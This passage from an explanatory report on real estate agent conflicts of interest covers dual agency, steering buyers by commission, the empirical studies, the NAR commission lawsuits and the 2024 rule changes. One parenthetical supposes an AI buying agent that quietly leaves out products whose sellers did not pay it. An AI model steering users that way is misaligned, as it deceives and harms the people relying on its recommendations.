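If buyers don't suspect anything, nothing deters the agent from steering them to the in-house listing, and even a small bonus is enough reason to do it. For example, an agent paid $8,000 for the in-house sale and $7,500 for the other earns about 7% more by steering. If buyers know about the bonus, some will stop following the agent's recommendations, and the agent may earn nothing. This risk deters the agent more when the difference in quality between the two houses is larger. Telling buyers about the conflict should therefore prevent the worst mismatches first.

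Han and Hong tested this using Ontario's Real Estate and Business Brokerages Act, which took effect in March 2006 and required an agent with clients on both sides to explain the relationship to them in writing "at the earliest predictable opportunity and before any offer is made". Han and Hong couldn't observe bonuses, so they looked for situations where a bonus was likely or would be especially tempting. Firms that take a cut of every commission profit from handling both sides, while firms that charge agents a fixed fee do not. A bonus matters more to an agent when the commission offered on a listing is below the usual 2.5 percent.

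Before the law, agents at firms that took a cut were 1.1 percentage points more likely to make an in-house sale. When the listing also offered a low commission, the difference was 4.2 points. These gaps don't prove that agents were promoting their firms' listings, since the firms might simply have had homes that suited their buyers. The law made it possible to tell the two explanations apart. A written warning doesn't change how well a firm's houses suit its buyers, so well-matched sales should continue as before. Promoted sales should fall, and fall most where bonuses are likeliest. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

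promotion that the law prevented = gap before the law − gap after the law

The gap shrank substantially after March 2006. This drop measures promotion only if nothing else at that time affected high-commission and low-commission sales differently, or affected firms differently depending on their pay schemes. Han and Hong found similar results when they allowed each firm's in-house rate to shift after the law, and they saw no change in the kinds of houses sold under different commissions. However, a low commission offer might also lead to in-house sales just by keeping outside agents away, even if no one promoted the house to an in-house buyer.

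This comparison shows that some promotion took place, but not how many buyers ended up with the wrong house. To estimate that number, Han and Hong inferred each buyer's tastes from the house the buyer chose (someone who paid extra for a large lot, for instance, presumably values land). They then calculated whether similar homes listed by other firms would have suited the buyer better, after taking account of price. About 64 percent of in-house buyers bought a house that fit their preferences at least as well as those homes would have. The other 36 percent would have done better with another firm's listing, and their median loss was $18,440.

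The share of good matches rose from 62 percent before the law to 68 percent after it. Han and Hong also estimate that 18.8 percent of sales would have been in-house without the law, compared with the actual 17.4 percent. In the 2015 version of the study, they estimated the total benefit to buyers at $690 million.

The 36 percent figure could overstate or understate misconduct. Some of these buyers may have knowingly accepted a less suitable house because the in-house sale was quicker or easier. Agents may also have pushed listings that happened to suit the buyer, and those count as good matches. The model can misestimate a buyer's tastes, too. Han and Hong checked it on people who bought from other firms, who had no reason to be mismatched in this way, and it classed 95 percent of them as well matched. But this test was easy to pass, because the model automatically counted a purchase as a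 good match if the agent's own firm had nothing similar for sale.

### Keeping outside buyers away

A listing agent can also make an in-house sale more likely by making the house less visible or less rewarding to other agents. Li and Waller looked for signs of this in about 313,000 listings from central Virginia between 1999 and 2015. Listings that led to in-house sales had shorter descriptions and averaged 4.5 photos, compared with 6.5 for the rest. Waller told Inman (2019) that other brokers are likely to overlook a house without pictures because they can't easily tell whether they like it.

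Sparse listings could be a result of in-house sales as well as a cause. An agent who already has a buyer has little reason to take photographs. About 17 percent of the in-house listings sold within days, compared with 4 percent of the others. In many of these quick in-house sales, the agent probably entered the house in the MLS when the deal was nearly done. Sellers can contribute too, for example by bargaining for a low total commission that leaves less for the buyer's agent.

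Listings that offered outside agents a lower commission were also more likely to sell in-house. In the Virginia data, roughly 23 percent of listings offering less than 2 percent ended in an in-house sale, compared with about 10 percent of those offering more than 3 percent. The published successor to the draft, Waller and Li (2026), *Determinants of dual agency transactions*, gives a much larger difference of 57.6 percentage points in predicted probability. This is so far above the raw gap that it must depend heavily on the statistical model or on changes to the sample. The finding on house prices also reversed between the two versions, with expensive homes less likely to sell in-house in the draft and more likely in the published paper. The results are therefore better evidence that low offers and in-house sales are correlated than of how strongly one causes the other.

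An agent who wants to exclude outside buyers altogether can keep the house off the MLS. Cory Tanzer, a Chicago broker, gave RISMedia an example of what a seller can lose this way. A townhouse was listed on a private network, and a buyer offered the full asking price of $699,000 without seeing it. The owners decided to test the open market first, and after more than 30 showings in one weekend, they sold it for more than the asking price.

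Research on private sales is as contested as research on dual agency. Zillow found that homes sold off the MLS typically sold for 1.3 percent less. Compass, a brokerage that promotes private listings, says homes sell for 2.9 percent more under its marketing plan, which begins with a private phase. RISMedia cites a study by Darren Hayunga of the University of Georgia, covering more than 20 years, which found that off-MLS homes sold for more. Carrillo points out that buyers can lose from private sales even when they pay less, because they may miss the house they would have liked best.

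### The case for in-house sales

A firm that knows many buyers and many houses in one neighborhood can sometimes match them faster than two firms could. Han and Hong's model supports this. The 64 percent of in-house buyers with a good match typically valued the house at about $25,500 more than the alternatives at other firms. Larger firms also produced better matches, presumably because they had more listings. Kadiyali and colleagues conclude that a ban on one firm representing both sides would probably do little for buyers and sellers as a whole.

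Most of the studies also find that in-house sales are faster, but part of this difference may come from how researchers measure time on the market. They count from the day the house enters the MLS, so if an agent first spends three weeks looking for an unrepresented buyer, those weeks are left out. Brobeck notes that agents who hope to collect both halves of the commission have a strong incentive to delay listing for this reason.

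Clients might also save on commission. An agent who handles both sides has less coordinating to do, and Brobeck reports that some agents take a percentage point off their fee. On a $500,000 home that would save the seller $5,000, more than twice the loss Zillow estimates for a typical sale. But nobody has measured how often agents offer the discount, and sellers have to know to ask for it.

### Consent, lawsuits and bans

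A client's signature doesn't always protect a firm that represents both sides of a sale. In the early 1990s, clients brought class actions against Edina Realty, a large Minnesota brokerage, over such sales. In *Dismuke v. Edina Realty* (1993), a state court ruled that following the disclosure statute was not enough, because the older common law of agency also required the firm to explain the conflict well enough for clients to give informed consent.

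The California Supreme Court later ruled in *Horiike v. Coldwell Banker* that the firm in an in-house sale owes a fiduciary duty to both the seller and the buyer. A jury then found that Coldwell Banker had not breached that duty, but by then the dispute had lasted years. Brobeck suggests that fear of such lawsuits may help explain why dual agency seems to have become less common over the past two decades.

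Eight US states prohibit dual agency, according to Li and Waller, but a firm can still earn both halves of the commission in every state. Alaska, Colorado, Maryland and Texas allow designated agency, while Florida, Kansas and Oklahoma allow transaction brokerage. British Columbia banned dual agency in June 2018, except in remote areas with few agents. The province also lets two agents from one firm represent opposite sides.

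US bans on dual agency haven't consistently stopped one agent from handling both sides of a sale. Florida and Oklahoma both prohibit dual agency, but in Brobeck's 2021 data a single agent handled both sides in 10.8 percent of sales in Orlando and 9.0 percent in Oklahoma City, close to the overall average of 9.4 percent. Clients there had lost the agent's loyalty but still faced the same financial conflict. A listing agent can often avoid the ban by treating the buyer as an unrepresented customer, which leaves the buyer with less help than a dual agent would have given. Rates also differ widely between places in states that allow designated agency. In Houston, such sales never exceeded 1 percent between 2000 and 2010, while a listing service in Rockville, Maryland, reported a rate of 10.1 percent in 2010.

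## Steering buyers toward homes that pay higher commissions

A buyer's agent can gain from steering even when the agent's firm has no listing of its own, because some sellers offer more commission than others. Suppose two $400,000 homes suit a buyer equally well, but one seller offers the agent's firm 2.5 percent and the other offers 2 percent. An agent who receives 60 percent of the firm's commission would earn $6,000 on the first home and $4,800 on the second.

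If the buyer would otherwise choose the 2 percent home, the agent gains $1,200 by steering them to the other one. The agent also takes a risk, so steering pays only if

$1,200 > chance that the client notices × cost to the agent if the client notices

A client who notices the steering may switch agents, which costs this agent $6,000, and may warn a friend, which could cost another $6,000. With $12,000 at stake, steering pays as long as the chance of discovery is below 10 percent. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected cost is $120, and a gap of just over 0.05 percentage points between the two commissions makes steering worthwhile.

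An agent who hides a house may also lose the sale. If the agent could count on $4,800 from the 2 percent home, steering the buyer away from it pays off only if the chance of selling the higher-commission home is more than 80 percent. Steering is therefore most tempting when the buyer has plenty of similar homes to choose from. In 2021, when buyers often had to bid on several homes before a seller accepted, agents had more reason to show them everything.

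### Why buyers rarely notice a missing house

Agents look through new listings in the MLS and forward the ones they think might suit the client. The buyer can judge those listings but has no record of the ones the agent passed over. If the buyer later hears about a house the agent didn't send, the agent could have left it out for many innocent reasons, such as thinking it was overpriced or remembering that the client hated busy roads.

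Until 2021, NAR's rules also kept most buyers from seeing the commissions, while agents could filter their searches by commission. Few agents seem to have used the filter. One large California listing service said fewer than 2 percent of its 250,000 saved searches filtered by commission. But agents can also read the commission offer on each listing without filtering.

Redfin began publishing commissions in February 2021. As Barry and colleagues point out, this does little for a buyer whose agent has already weeded out the low-commission homes, because the buyer never sees what those homes offered. (An AI buying agent that left out products whose sellers didn't pay would be just as hard to catch.)

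Agents can also steer a client away from a house the client already knows about. They can say that the owner wouldn't arrange a visit, or dwell on a flaw such as an old roof during the tour. This is riskier for the agent than never mentioning a house, because the client can check what the agent said.

### A model of paid advice

The economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani analyzed this kind of conflict in "Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks" (2012). In their model, two sellers, A and B, compete for a customer who can't tell which product is the better match and relies on an adviser. The adviser knows the probability q that A's product is the better match. Seller A pays the adviser f_A for a sale, and seller B pays f_B. The adviser also gains w if the customer gets the better match, because of conscience, reputation or fear of a lawsuit.

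Recommending A is worth f_A + qw to the adviser, and recommending B is worth f_B + (1 − q)w. The adviser therefore recommends A when

q > 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / 2w

If the payments are equal, the adviser recommends the product that is more likely to suit the customer. Of the two $400,000 homes, A pays the agent $1,200 more. If a good match is worth $6,000 to the agent, the cutoff probability for recommending A falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the agent recommends A even when there is a 59 percent chance that B would suit the buyer better. If a good match is worth only $1,200, the cutoff is zero and the agent always recommends A.

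The bias depends on the difference between the payments, not on their size. Each seller therefore tries to outbid the other, raising its payment until the extra sales no longer cover the cost. Two sellers with the same costs end up paying the same amount, so the advice is unbiased even though both are paying the adviser. They pay more when the adviser cares less about a good match, because each extra dollar then sways more recommendations. A seller with lower costs than its rival can afford to pay more and wins more of the recommendations.

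The model can explain why a market might have large payments to advisers and little visible bias. It fits home sales less well in one respect, because sellers rarely try to outbid each other on commissions, and nearly all offer one of the same few round numbers.

### How the fear of steering keeps commissions up

The going rate is the commission that most listings in a local market offer to buyers' agents. Barry and colleagues found that in 28 of 34 large US markets, more than half of listings offered the same rate. In most markets, only about 1 percent of listings offered a commission below 2 percent.

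A seller who offers the buyer's agent 2 percent instead of 2.5 percent on a $400,000 home saves $2,000. But if nearby sellers all offer 2.5 percent, the agent can easily take buyers to their homes instead, and the seller may be left paying two mortgages. A seller who believes agents steer will probably pay the going rate. When nearly everyone pays it, agents see few homes with low commissions to steer buyers away from, so sellers rarely find out whether agents would do so.

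Listing agents often warn sellers that buyers' agents may steer clients away from homes that pay lower commissions. Barry and colleagues quote training scripts from two national brokerages, Coldwell Banker and Keller Williams, for use when a seller asks to cut the buyer's agent's commission. The listing agent asks the seller to imagine being a buyer's agent and to say which homes they would show, those that pay 3 percent or those that pay 2.5 percent. Listing agents have their own reasons to give this warning, since cutting the buyer's agent's share of the commission tends to reduce theirs too.

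Steering makes it hard for a cheaper broker to win business. A broker who charges 4 percent instead of 5 will normally offer buyers' agents 2 percent, and if those agents stay away, the broker's listings will sit unsold. The broker could instead offer them the full 2.5 percent and keep only 1.5 percent. But the US Department of Justice argued in 2007 that buyers' agents might avoid even these listings. Most of these agents also work for sellers, and a cheap rival's success would make their own fees harder to justify. In a 2014 Inman survey, half of the agents agreed that some brokers don't offer discounts because they fear other agents will refuse to show their listings.

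According to the FTC staff report of 1983, the largest brokerage in Minneapolis once cut the buyer's agent's share of the commission from 45 to 40 percent, then went back to the old split when its stock of unsold homes began to grow. Barwick and colleagues followed brokerages around Boston that opened in 1999 or later. At first, firms that started with low commissions and those that started with high ones were about equally unlikely to be in the top quarter by revenue. By 2011, the high-commission firms were 17 percent more likely to be there. The pattern was the same when the economists ranked firms by number of listings, so higher fees alone don't explain it. Better firms may have charged more from the start, although the gap remained after adjusting for the differences the economists could measure.

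Rates did move a little. The share of Boston-area listings offering 2.5 percent fell from about 74 percent in 1998 to 49 percent in 2005, when many new agents were entering the business. By 2011 it had risen to 62 percent.

The rule that sellers must offer the buyer's agent a commission doesn't seem to be what kept rates high. The listing service that covers Seattle dropped its version of the rule in October 2019. Two years later, over 95 percent of Seattle listings in Barry and colleagues' data still offered at least the going rate of 2.5 percent.

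Kim (2025), in *The Equilibrium Impacts of Broker Incentives in the Real Estate Market*, estimated how much sellers' fear of steering raises commissions, using sales in Riverside, California, from 2009 to 2015. If sellers considered only the fee, a broker who raised it by 1 percent would lose about 5 percent of its business. But a higher fee also makes the home more attractive to buyers' agents, so the broker loses only 2.9 percent and can charge more. The average commission was 2.7 percent for each side of the sale. Kim estimates that 1.0 point of this covered the broker's costs and 1.7 points were markup, and attributes 45 percent of the markup to the threat of steering, or about $3,000 per side on a $400,000 home. The estimate depends on Kim's model of how buyers, sellers and brokers behave. It also assumes that listing agents earned the same rate as buyers' agents, because the data included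 only buyers' agents' commissions.

### Low-commission homes around Boston

If agents steer buyers, homes with lower commissions for buying agents should be harder to sell. Barwick and colleagues tested this with 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011, counting any commission below 2.5 percent as low. About a third of the listings had low commissions, most of them 2 percent.

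In the same market and year, low-commission homes were 9 percentage points less likely to sell than the rest. Some of them may have been worse homes, so the economists turned to 344,832 listings of properties that had been on the market more than once. Many of these properties had offered a low commission in one listing and a high one in another. With controls for the house, the seller, the listing agent and the agent's firm, the gap was 5 percentage points. Since 56 percent of these listings sold, a low commission was associated with losing about one sale in eleven.

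The low-commission homes that did sell took about eight days (12 percent) longer and went for practically the same price. Sellers who found a buyer therefore kept what they had saved on commission.

Listing agents may also have put less work into homes that offered buyers' agents a low commission. The two sides usually split the commission evenly, so a low offer to the buyer's agent probably meant low pay for the listing agent too. Barwick and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. The gap was also 5 points among new homes, which take less effort to sell. When they compared listings by the same agent, the gap shrank to 3 points but remained statistically significant.

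They then compared homes of the same type that one agent had listed in the same year, with expected commissions within $500 of each other. For example, a $500,000 home at 2 percent and a $400,000 home at 2.5 percent each bring the listing firm $10,000, so the listing agent has equal reason to work on both. But at any given price, the buyer's agent earns more when the rate is higher. The low-commission homes were again 5 percentage points less likely to sell. Because homes with different rates but similar total commissions must differ in price, this test depends on the controls for size, condition and other features.

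Patient sellers could also explain the pattern. Someone in no hurry might offer a low commission, ask for a high price and take the house off the market if nobody pays it. To measure patience, the economists compared each asking price with the price they would expect for such a house, and sorted sellers by the difference into 10 groups and then into 100. The gap stayed at about 5 points. They also matched listings to property deeds to find people who had sold more than once, and the gap between each seller's low-commission listings and their others was 7 points.

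Several details fit steering better than they fit lazy listing agents or stubborn sellers. Compared with homes that offered more than 2.5 percent, those that offered exactly 2.5 percent were 3 percentage points less likely to sell, and those that offered less were 8 points less likely. A low commission hurt a listing more when more of the neighboring homes offered a high one, as one would expect if agents were steering buyers to those homes. It also did more harm to listings from new independent firms, which depend heavily on other firms' agents to bring buyers. Larger brokerages bought fewer low-commission homes for their clients than smaller ones. But nobody observed the agents' choices directly, and the data cover only one region.

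On average, sellers who cut the commission came out ahead if they could wait and eventually sold. On a home at the average price of $479,000, cutting the total commission by 1 percentage point saved the seller $4,790. The sale took about 20 days longer, counting from the first time the house went on the market. Barwick and colleagues put the yearly cost of owning a home at 5.3 percent of its value, so 20 days cost about $1,400.

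Low-commission homes were 5 percentage points more likely to take at least six months to sell, a delay that would cost about $12,700, and some never sold. A family that needs the money from the sale for its next house may reasonably pay $4,790 to reduce that risk.

### Page views on Redfin

Barry and colleagues looked for steering at an earlier stage, when buyers decide which homes to look at. Redfin displayed how many times people had viewed each listing. If agents leave low-commission homes out of the lists they send, fewer buyers will hear about those homes and look them up on Redfin.

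The data cover 264,139 listings in more than thirty large markets between June 2021 and February 2022. Because a 2.5 percent commission was normal in Los Angeles but low in Austin, Barry and colleagues grouped offers by how far they fell below the local going rate. They counted page views about eight days after each home appeared on the site. They controlled for location, size, age, type of home, asking price, the listing agent's firm and whether the asking price exceeded Redfin's estimate of the home's value.

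| Commission offered | Page views | Time to sell | Odds of selling within 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly below the going rate | 4.1% fewer | 15.5% longer | 22% lower |
| Further below, but at least 2% | 4.1% fewer | 16.9% longer | 33% lower |
| Under 2% | 8.2% fewer | 32.7% longer | 51% lower |

Odds are the chance of selling divided by the chance of not selling, so they can fall by half while most homes still sell. In a typical market, homes that offered commissions under 2 percent had an estimated 75 percent higher risk of not selling. In Atlanta, even a slightly low offer raised a typical home's risk of not selling from 11.6 to 16.8 percent. If agents react this way to small cuts, sellers can't lower the going rate gradually.

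Most people who browse Redfin, including many who are curious about their neighbors' asking prices, haven't come because an agent sent them a listing. Even a small drop in page views could therefore mean that agents often leave out the lowest-paying homes. Nobody knows what share of views comes from agents' recommendations. If it were a quarter, an 8.2 percent drop would mean that agents left out those homes about a third of the time, and if it were 15 percent, more than half the time.

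The drop in page views doesn't seem to come from low-commission sellers hiring worse listing agents. When Barry and colleagues repeated the analysis using only agents who had at least one low-commission listing, the drop was slightly larger, at 11 percent for offers under 2 percent. Low-commission sellers also didn't overprice their homes. If anything, they priced them a little lower than other sellers did.

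The figures for offers under 2 percent need more caution than the rest because few sellers made such offers. The page-view data for Austin include 23 of these listings, compared with 8,757 at the going rate or above. Sellers who make such low offers may also differ in other ways, such as being slow to answer requests for a visit. Barry and colleagues reply that these sellers took no longer than others to complete a sale after signing a contract, but that doesn't show how quickly they answered such requests before they had a buyer. The 32.7 percent figure also leaves out homes that found a buyer within eight days or took more than 180 days.

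One of the three researchers, Will Fried, had worked as a data scientist at REX, a discount brokerage that stood to gain from evidence of steering. REX also paid to collect the listing data. The researchers have published their data and code, so others can check the results. Redfin stopped showing page views in July 2022 and later called the counts unreliable. Random counting errors would make the results less precise, but errors would create a false link to commissions only if Redfin had miscounted low-commission listings differently from others.

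### Recorded calls and hidden cameras

REX also had more direct evidence. It generally kept its listings off the MLS and didn't commit its sellers to paying the buyer's agent, so agents who wanted to show a REX home often phoned to ask what they would earn. REX says it has recordings of more than 700 calls in which agents refused to show its homes because of the commission. In about 100 of these, the agent hung up. In one call that REX released, the agent said they would tell the client the house had already been sold. Some agents said their firms didn't let them accept less than a set minimum commission.

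The recordings show that some agents steer, and that some will say so even after a warning about recording. We can't tell from them how common steering is, because REX chose which calls to release and hasn't said how many agents agreed to visit. Some callers may also have objected to REX itself; one refused to "aid in the demise of my profession."

In 2021, journalists from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) posed as buyers and asked three agents to find them a house. The journalists already knew of one that met their criteria, but its owner was offering the buyer's agent a 1 percent commission instead of the usual 2.5 percent. The 1 percent commission would still have been more than $14,000.

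One agent agreed to show the house but said it was overpriced and that most agents wouldn't show it because of the commission. Another said they had called the owner but couldn't arrange a visit, and suggested that the tenants might be the problem. The owner had no tenants and said nobody had called. The last agent said the house was overpriced by $200,000 and that the owner wouldn't negotiate. According to the owner, this agent had asked about the commission and, after hearing it, said they would keep their clients to themselves.

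The journalists then phoned 25 listing agents, posing as home sellers, and 22 warned them that a low commission would keep buyers' agents away. Three buyers' agents are too few to estimate how common steering is, but a real buyer would have had no reason to doubt the story about the tenants.

Opendoor, a company that buys and resells thousands of homes, can try different commissions in a way that most sellers can't. In Atlanta, where the going rate was 3 percent, it tried offering 1.5 percent and later settled on 2 to 2.25 percent. Mike DelPrete, a real estate analyst who tracked the offers, inferred that the company was looking for the lowest commission that wouldn't slow its sales. If so, Opendoor decided that 1.5 percent was too low but that it didn't need to pay the full 3 percent.

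### The industry's replies

NAR and the large brokerages, which faced a series of lawsuits over commissions, have denied that agents steer, citing the duty of loyalty and NAR's code of ethics. Agents do owe this duty, but few face a penalty for breaking it. After the CBC broadcast, Ontario's regulator reminded agents that steering is illegal and referred the matter to the national trade association, which said it wasn't responsible. Barry and colleagues found no sign that anyone had disciplined the agents.

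Another reply is that agents depend on repeat business and referrals. A NAR spokesman said that brokers who showed only high-commission homes "wouldn't be in business very long." That may be true, but agents could produce the Boston and Redfin results by leaving out only some houses, which clients rarely notice.

The industry has a stronger case when it argues that buyers can now find homes for themselves online. In NAR's 2023 survey, 51 percent of buyers said they had found their home on the internet. Only 29 percent said their agent had found it, compared with 54 percent in the FTC's survey around 1980. But agents still influence which homes buyers look at. Barry and colleagues surveyed 184 people who had recently bought a home with an agent's help. Ninety-two percent said the agent had sent them listings, and the typical buyer had looked at 70 percent of the homes the agent recommended.

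Websites do not appear to have ended steering. By 2021, homes that offered slightly less than the going commission rate still took about 15 percent longer to sell than other homes. In the older Boston data, low-commission homes took 12 percent longer. The two studies define a low commission differently, so the higher figure doesn't show that steering has grown.

The most direct challenge to these findings came in 2024 from Bright MLS, a listing service whose area includes Washington, D.C., and Philadelphia. Its chief economist, Lisa Sturtevant, analyzed its data and concluded that homes with higher commissions took longer to sell than similar homes with lower ones. Barry and colleagues reply that the analysis fitted a single straight line through all the commission rates. In Philadelphia, more than seven listings offered above the going rate for every one that offered less, so the line mostly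 reflects the difference between normal and generous offers. Owners of hard-to-sell houses may offer extra to attract agents, and their homes would sell slowly despite the high commission. Bright didn't release its data, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right. Around Boston, where Barry and colleagues could compare the same house at different commissions, houses tended to sell faster when the offer was above 2.5 percent.

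Sturtevant also objected that the Redfin analysis did not account for each home's attractiveness, photographs or written description. Barry and colleagues compared 30 photographs from each commission group and saw no obvious difference in quality, but this is a weak test. Descriptions can matter a great deal, as they did for the premium on agents' own homes in Atlanta and Phoenix.

The Boston results are less open to this objection, because Barwick and colleagues compared repeat listings of the same property and controlled for words such as "renovated" and "needs updating" in the descriptions. They could still have missed changes that the listing didn't mention, such as a new kitchen or a leak in the basement. But such changes could explain the results only if they made homes harder to sell mainly in the years when their owners offered agents lower commissions.

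## The commission lawsuits and what changed after the settlement

In 2019, home sellers filed two lawsuits that blamed high commissions on a rule brokers had made together. *Moehrl v. National Association of Realtors*, filed in Chicago, covered sellers in 20 local listing services. The other, known as *Sitzer/Burnett* after two of its plaintiffs, was filed in Kansas City and covered sellers mainly in Missouri. Both were class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim, against NAR and several large brokerages.

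### The case against the rule

NAR's handbook, as quoted by Barry and colleagues, had listing agents make "blanket unilateral offers of compensation" to the other members of the MLS and state the amount on each listing. A blanket offer went to every agent on the same terms, so an agent who had met the buyer that morning would earn as much as one who had worked with them for six months.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Brokerages compete with each other, so a rule they adopt through their trade association can count as such an agreement. The sellers argued that this rule made them pay for an agent who worked for the buyer. It also reduced pressure on price, because the buyer chose the agent but had no reason to compare fees. Without the rule, they said, buyers would have paid their own agents and negotiated the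 fees.

The defendants replied that the rule didn't set any rate, since an offer of $1 was enough to comply. The case therefore centered on whether agents steered buyers away from houses with low commission offers. If agents showed buyers every suitable house regardless of commission, sellers could safely have offered $1, and the rule would have done little harm. But sellers gained little from being allowed to make a low offer if agents then avoided their houses. The defendants denied that agents steer. They also argued that commission offers helped sellers attract buyers and let buyers with little cash have their own agent.

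Even if the rule was illegal, the damages depend on what sellers would have paid without it. For example, the seller of a $500,000 home might have paid the buyer's agent's firm 2.5 percent, or $12,500. If the seller would have paid that firm nothing without the rule, the overcharge was the full $12,500. If competition would have cut the fee to 1.5 percent and the seller would still have paid it, the overcharge was $5,000. If nearly all sellers would have kept offering 2.5 percent out of habit or fear, the overcharge was close to zero.

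### The verdict and the settlements

In October 2023 a jury in the Missouri case found for the sellers and ordered NAR, HomeServices of America and Keller Williams to pay $1.78 billion (Stempel, 2026, *US appeals court upholds big real estate settlement despite class members’ objections*). Antitrust law triples damages, so the defendants faced more than $5 billion in damages. Two other brokerage companies, Anywhere and RE/MAX, had settled before the trial.

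In March 2024, NAR agreed to pay $418 million and change its rules in a settlement that also ended its part in *Moehrl*. HomeServices, a Berkshire Hathaway subsidiary, agreed to pay $250 million. Other large brokerages could join NAR's deal by contributing money and changing their own practices, and the total passed $1 billion. Judge Stephen Bough approved the NAR settlement in November 2024.

The lawyers received $333 million in fees. The class has tens of millions of members, and if 30 million people shared the remaining $667 million or so equally, each would get about $22. Only people who file a claim are paid, so each gets more than that, but still a tiny fraction of a typical commission. Any large benefit to consumers would have to come from the new rules.

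Some buyers and sellers objected that the settlement gave up their claims for too little money, and that buyers and sellers had conflicting interests. The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit rejected their challenge on August 19, 2026, holding that any such conflict wasn't serious enough to make the settlement unfair. Patrick Knie, a lawyer for some of the objectors, told Stempel that they might appeal to the Supreme Court. Asbury (2026) reports in *Eighth Circuit affirms $110.6M in real estate settlements* that the court has also upheld further settlements worth $110.6 million.

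### Buyers' claims and the Justice Department

Buyers also claim that they were harmed, because sellers passed inflated commissions on to them through higher house prices. Federal antitrust law generally gives damages only to those who paid an overcharge directly, so buyers have relied largely on state law.

The homebuyers' oldest surviving case, *Batton*, dates from 2021. A later case, *Tuccori*, led to a 2026 settlement that other defendants could join, and NAR and several brokerages facing trial in *Batton* quickly did so. The settlement totals $120,334,500, according to the court notice *If you purchased a home* (United States District Court Northern District of Illinois, 2026). NAR's share is $52.25 million, according to *NAR homebuyer commission settlement hearing set for Nov. 2* (Han, 2026).

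The *Batton* plaintiffs went to the Seventh Circuit to try to intervene in the other case. *Several Retired Judges File to Formally Protest Tuccori Settlement Procedure* (McGuire, 2026) describes a brief that four retired federal judges filed in their support. The judges warned of a "reverse auction", in which defendants facing several sets of plaintiffs' lawyers settle with whichever will accept the least. NAR says the deal is fair and that a retired chief judge mediated it. The final approval hearing was scheduled for November 2, 2026.

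The Justice Department has separately investigated steering, in which agents direct buyers toward or away from homes because of the commission. In 2021 it demanded all of NAR's documents on the practice. NAR challenged the demand, arguing that the department had already closed its investigation. A federal appeals court sided with the department in April 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2025.

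The department also had doubts about the sellers' settlement. It told the court that requiring buyers to sign an agreement before touring a home might itself limit competition between agents, but Judge Bough approved the settlement shortly afterward with the requirement in place.

### The rules since August 2024

NAR's new rules took effect on August 17, 2024. Listing agents can no longer offer compensation to buyers' agents on the MLS. A seller may still offer it elsewhere, such as on the brokerage's website or in a phone call, and may agree to pay it in the sale contract. A seller can also advertise a general concession on the MLS, such as $10,000 toward the buyer's closing costs, provided the buyer doesn't have to spend it on an agent.

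An agent who works with a buyer must now have a signed agreement before they tour a home together. The agreement must state the agent's pay as a definite amount or rate, not "whatever the seller offers," and say that fees are negotiable. The agent can't accept more than the agreed amount from any source.

The last rule changes the incentive to steer. Suppose a buyer agrees to a fee of 2.5 percent and buys a $500,000 home. If the seller offers less than that, the buyer owes the difference:

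buyer's share = agreed fee − seller's payment (or zero, if the seller pays the full fee)

| Seller offers | Firm's pay under the old rules | Firm's pay under the agreement | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $15,000 | $12,500 | $0 |
| 2.5% | $12,500 | $12,500 | $0 |
| 2% | $10,000 | $12,500 | $2,500 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $12,500 | $7,500 |

If everyone keeps to the agreement, the agent earns the same on every house at a given price and has no reason to prefer one seller's offer to another's. But the house with the 1 percent offer now costs the buyer $7,500 more, so the buyer may want to avoid it. They can ask for a lower price to offset this, but the seller may refuse.

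In practice, an agent may know that a client can't find another $7,500. If the agent would have to give up part of the fee to save the sale, they again earn more from a house whose seller offers to cover the full fee. So the ceiling removes the reward for steering clients toward sellers who offer unusually high commissions, but it only weakens the incentive to steer them away from sellers who offer low ones.

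### Ways around the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the buyer's agreement, which agents can draft to suit themselves. Tanya Monestier, a law professor at the University at Buffalo who objected to the settlement in court, has pointed out several ways these agreements can defeat its purpose.

The simplest way for an agent to collect more is to change the agreement. For example, a buyer of a $500,000 house agrees to a 2.5 percent commission, the agent learns that the seller is offering 3 percent, and the agent asks the buyer to sign an amendment raising the rate. The buyer has little reason to refuse, because the seller appears to be paying the extra $2,500. But a seller willing to give up that money might have accepted $2,500 less for the house.

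An agent can get the same result with a short "touring agreement", which covers a few days or a single house. The parties sign the longer agreement only when the buyer wants to make an offer, and by then the agent can find out how much commission the seller will pay. The fee in the longer agreement is then based on that commission, much as it was before the lawsuits.

The agreement can also set a high ceiling from the start. A buyer might sign at 3.5 percent after the agent promises to accept whatever the seller offers. The agent would then earn $15,000 from a seller offering 3 percent and $10,000 from one offering 2 percent, as under the old rules. If the promise isn't in writing, the buyer also risks owing the difference between the seller's offer and 3.5 percent.

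An agent can do all of this without breaking the ban on MLS offers, so a regulator that checked only listings would see full compliance. To find the workarounds, the regulator would have to compare the first agreement each buyer signed with the fee the agent finally received.

Fees on top of the commission have also led to lawsuits. Han (2026), in *A $475 Compass fee*, reports on a Florida lawsuit over a transaction fee that Compass charged, and says lawyers expected others to file similar suits.

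### Earlier tests of the same ideas

Northwest MLS, the broker-owned service that covers the Seattle area, had already made two of the settlement's main changes. In 2019 it stopped requiring sellers to offer compensation, and it also allowed brokerages to show offers to the public. Nearly all sellers there still offered the usual rate. A Seattle seller who offered nothing in 2020 faced the same risk as a seller elsewhere who offered $1, because agents could see the offer on the MLS and take their clients to another house. The Seattle case is weaker evidence of what happens when offers leave the MLS altogether, or when buyers must agree on a fee in advance.

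Several states had already required written agreements between buyers and their agents. Banerjee and Paciorek confirmed such requirements in 15 states, starting with Minnesota in 1993. They used listings from 1995 to 2023 to compare commission offers before and after each law, controlling for house prices, lasting differences between states and nationwide changes over time.

They estimate that the laws lowered the offered rate by 0.03 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.12 points to a rise of about 0.06. On a $500,000 home, that rules out an average saving of much more than $600.

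But many of these agreements required less of agents than the 2024 rules do. A standard Oklahoma form that Banerjee and Paciorek reproduce lets the parties choose a retainer, a fixed sum or a percentage of the price. Another box lets the agent accept whatever the seller or listing broker offers. A buyer who ticked that box would have signed without learning how much the agent would be paid, let alone negotiating it. The 2024 rules prohibit that option, so they could have a larger effect than the state laws did, but only if agents don't recreate it through amendments.

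### What happened to commissions

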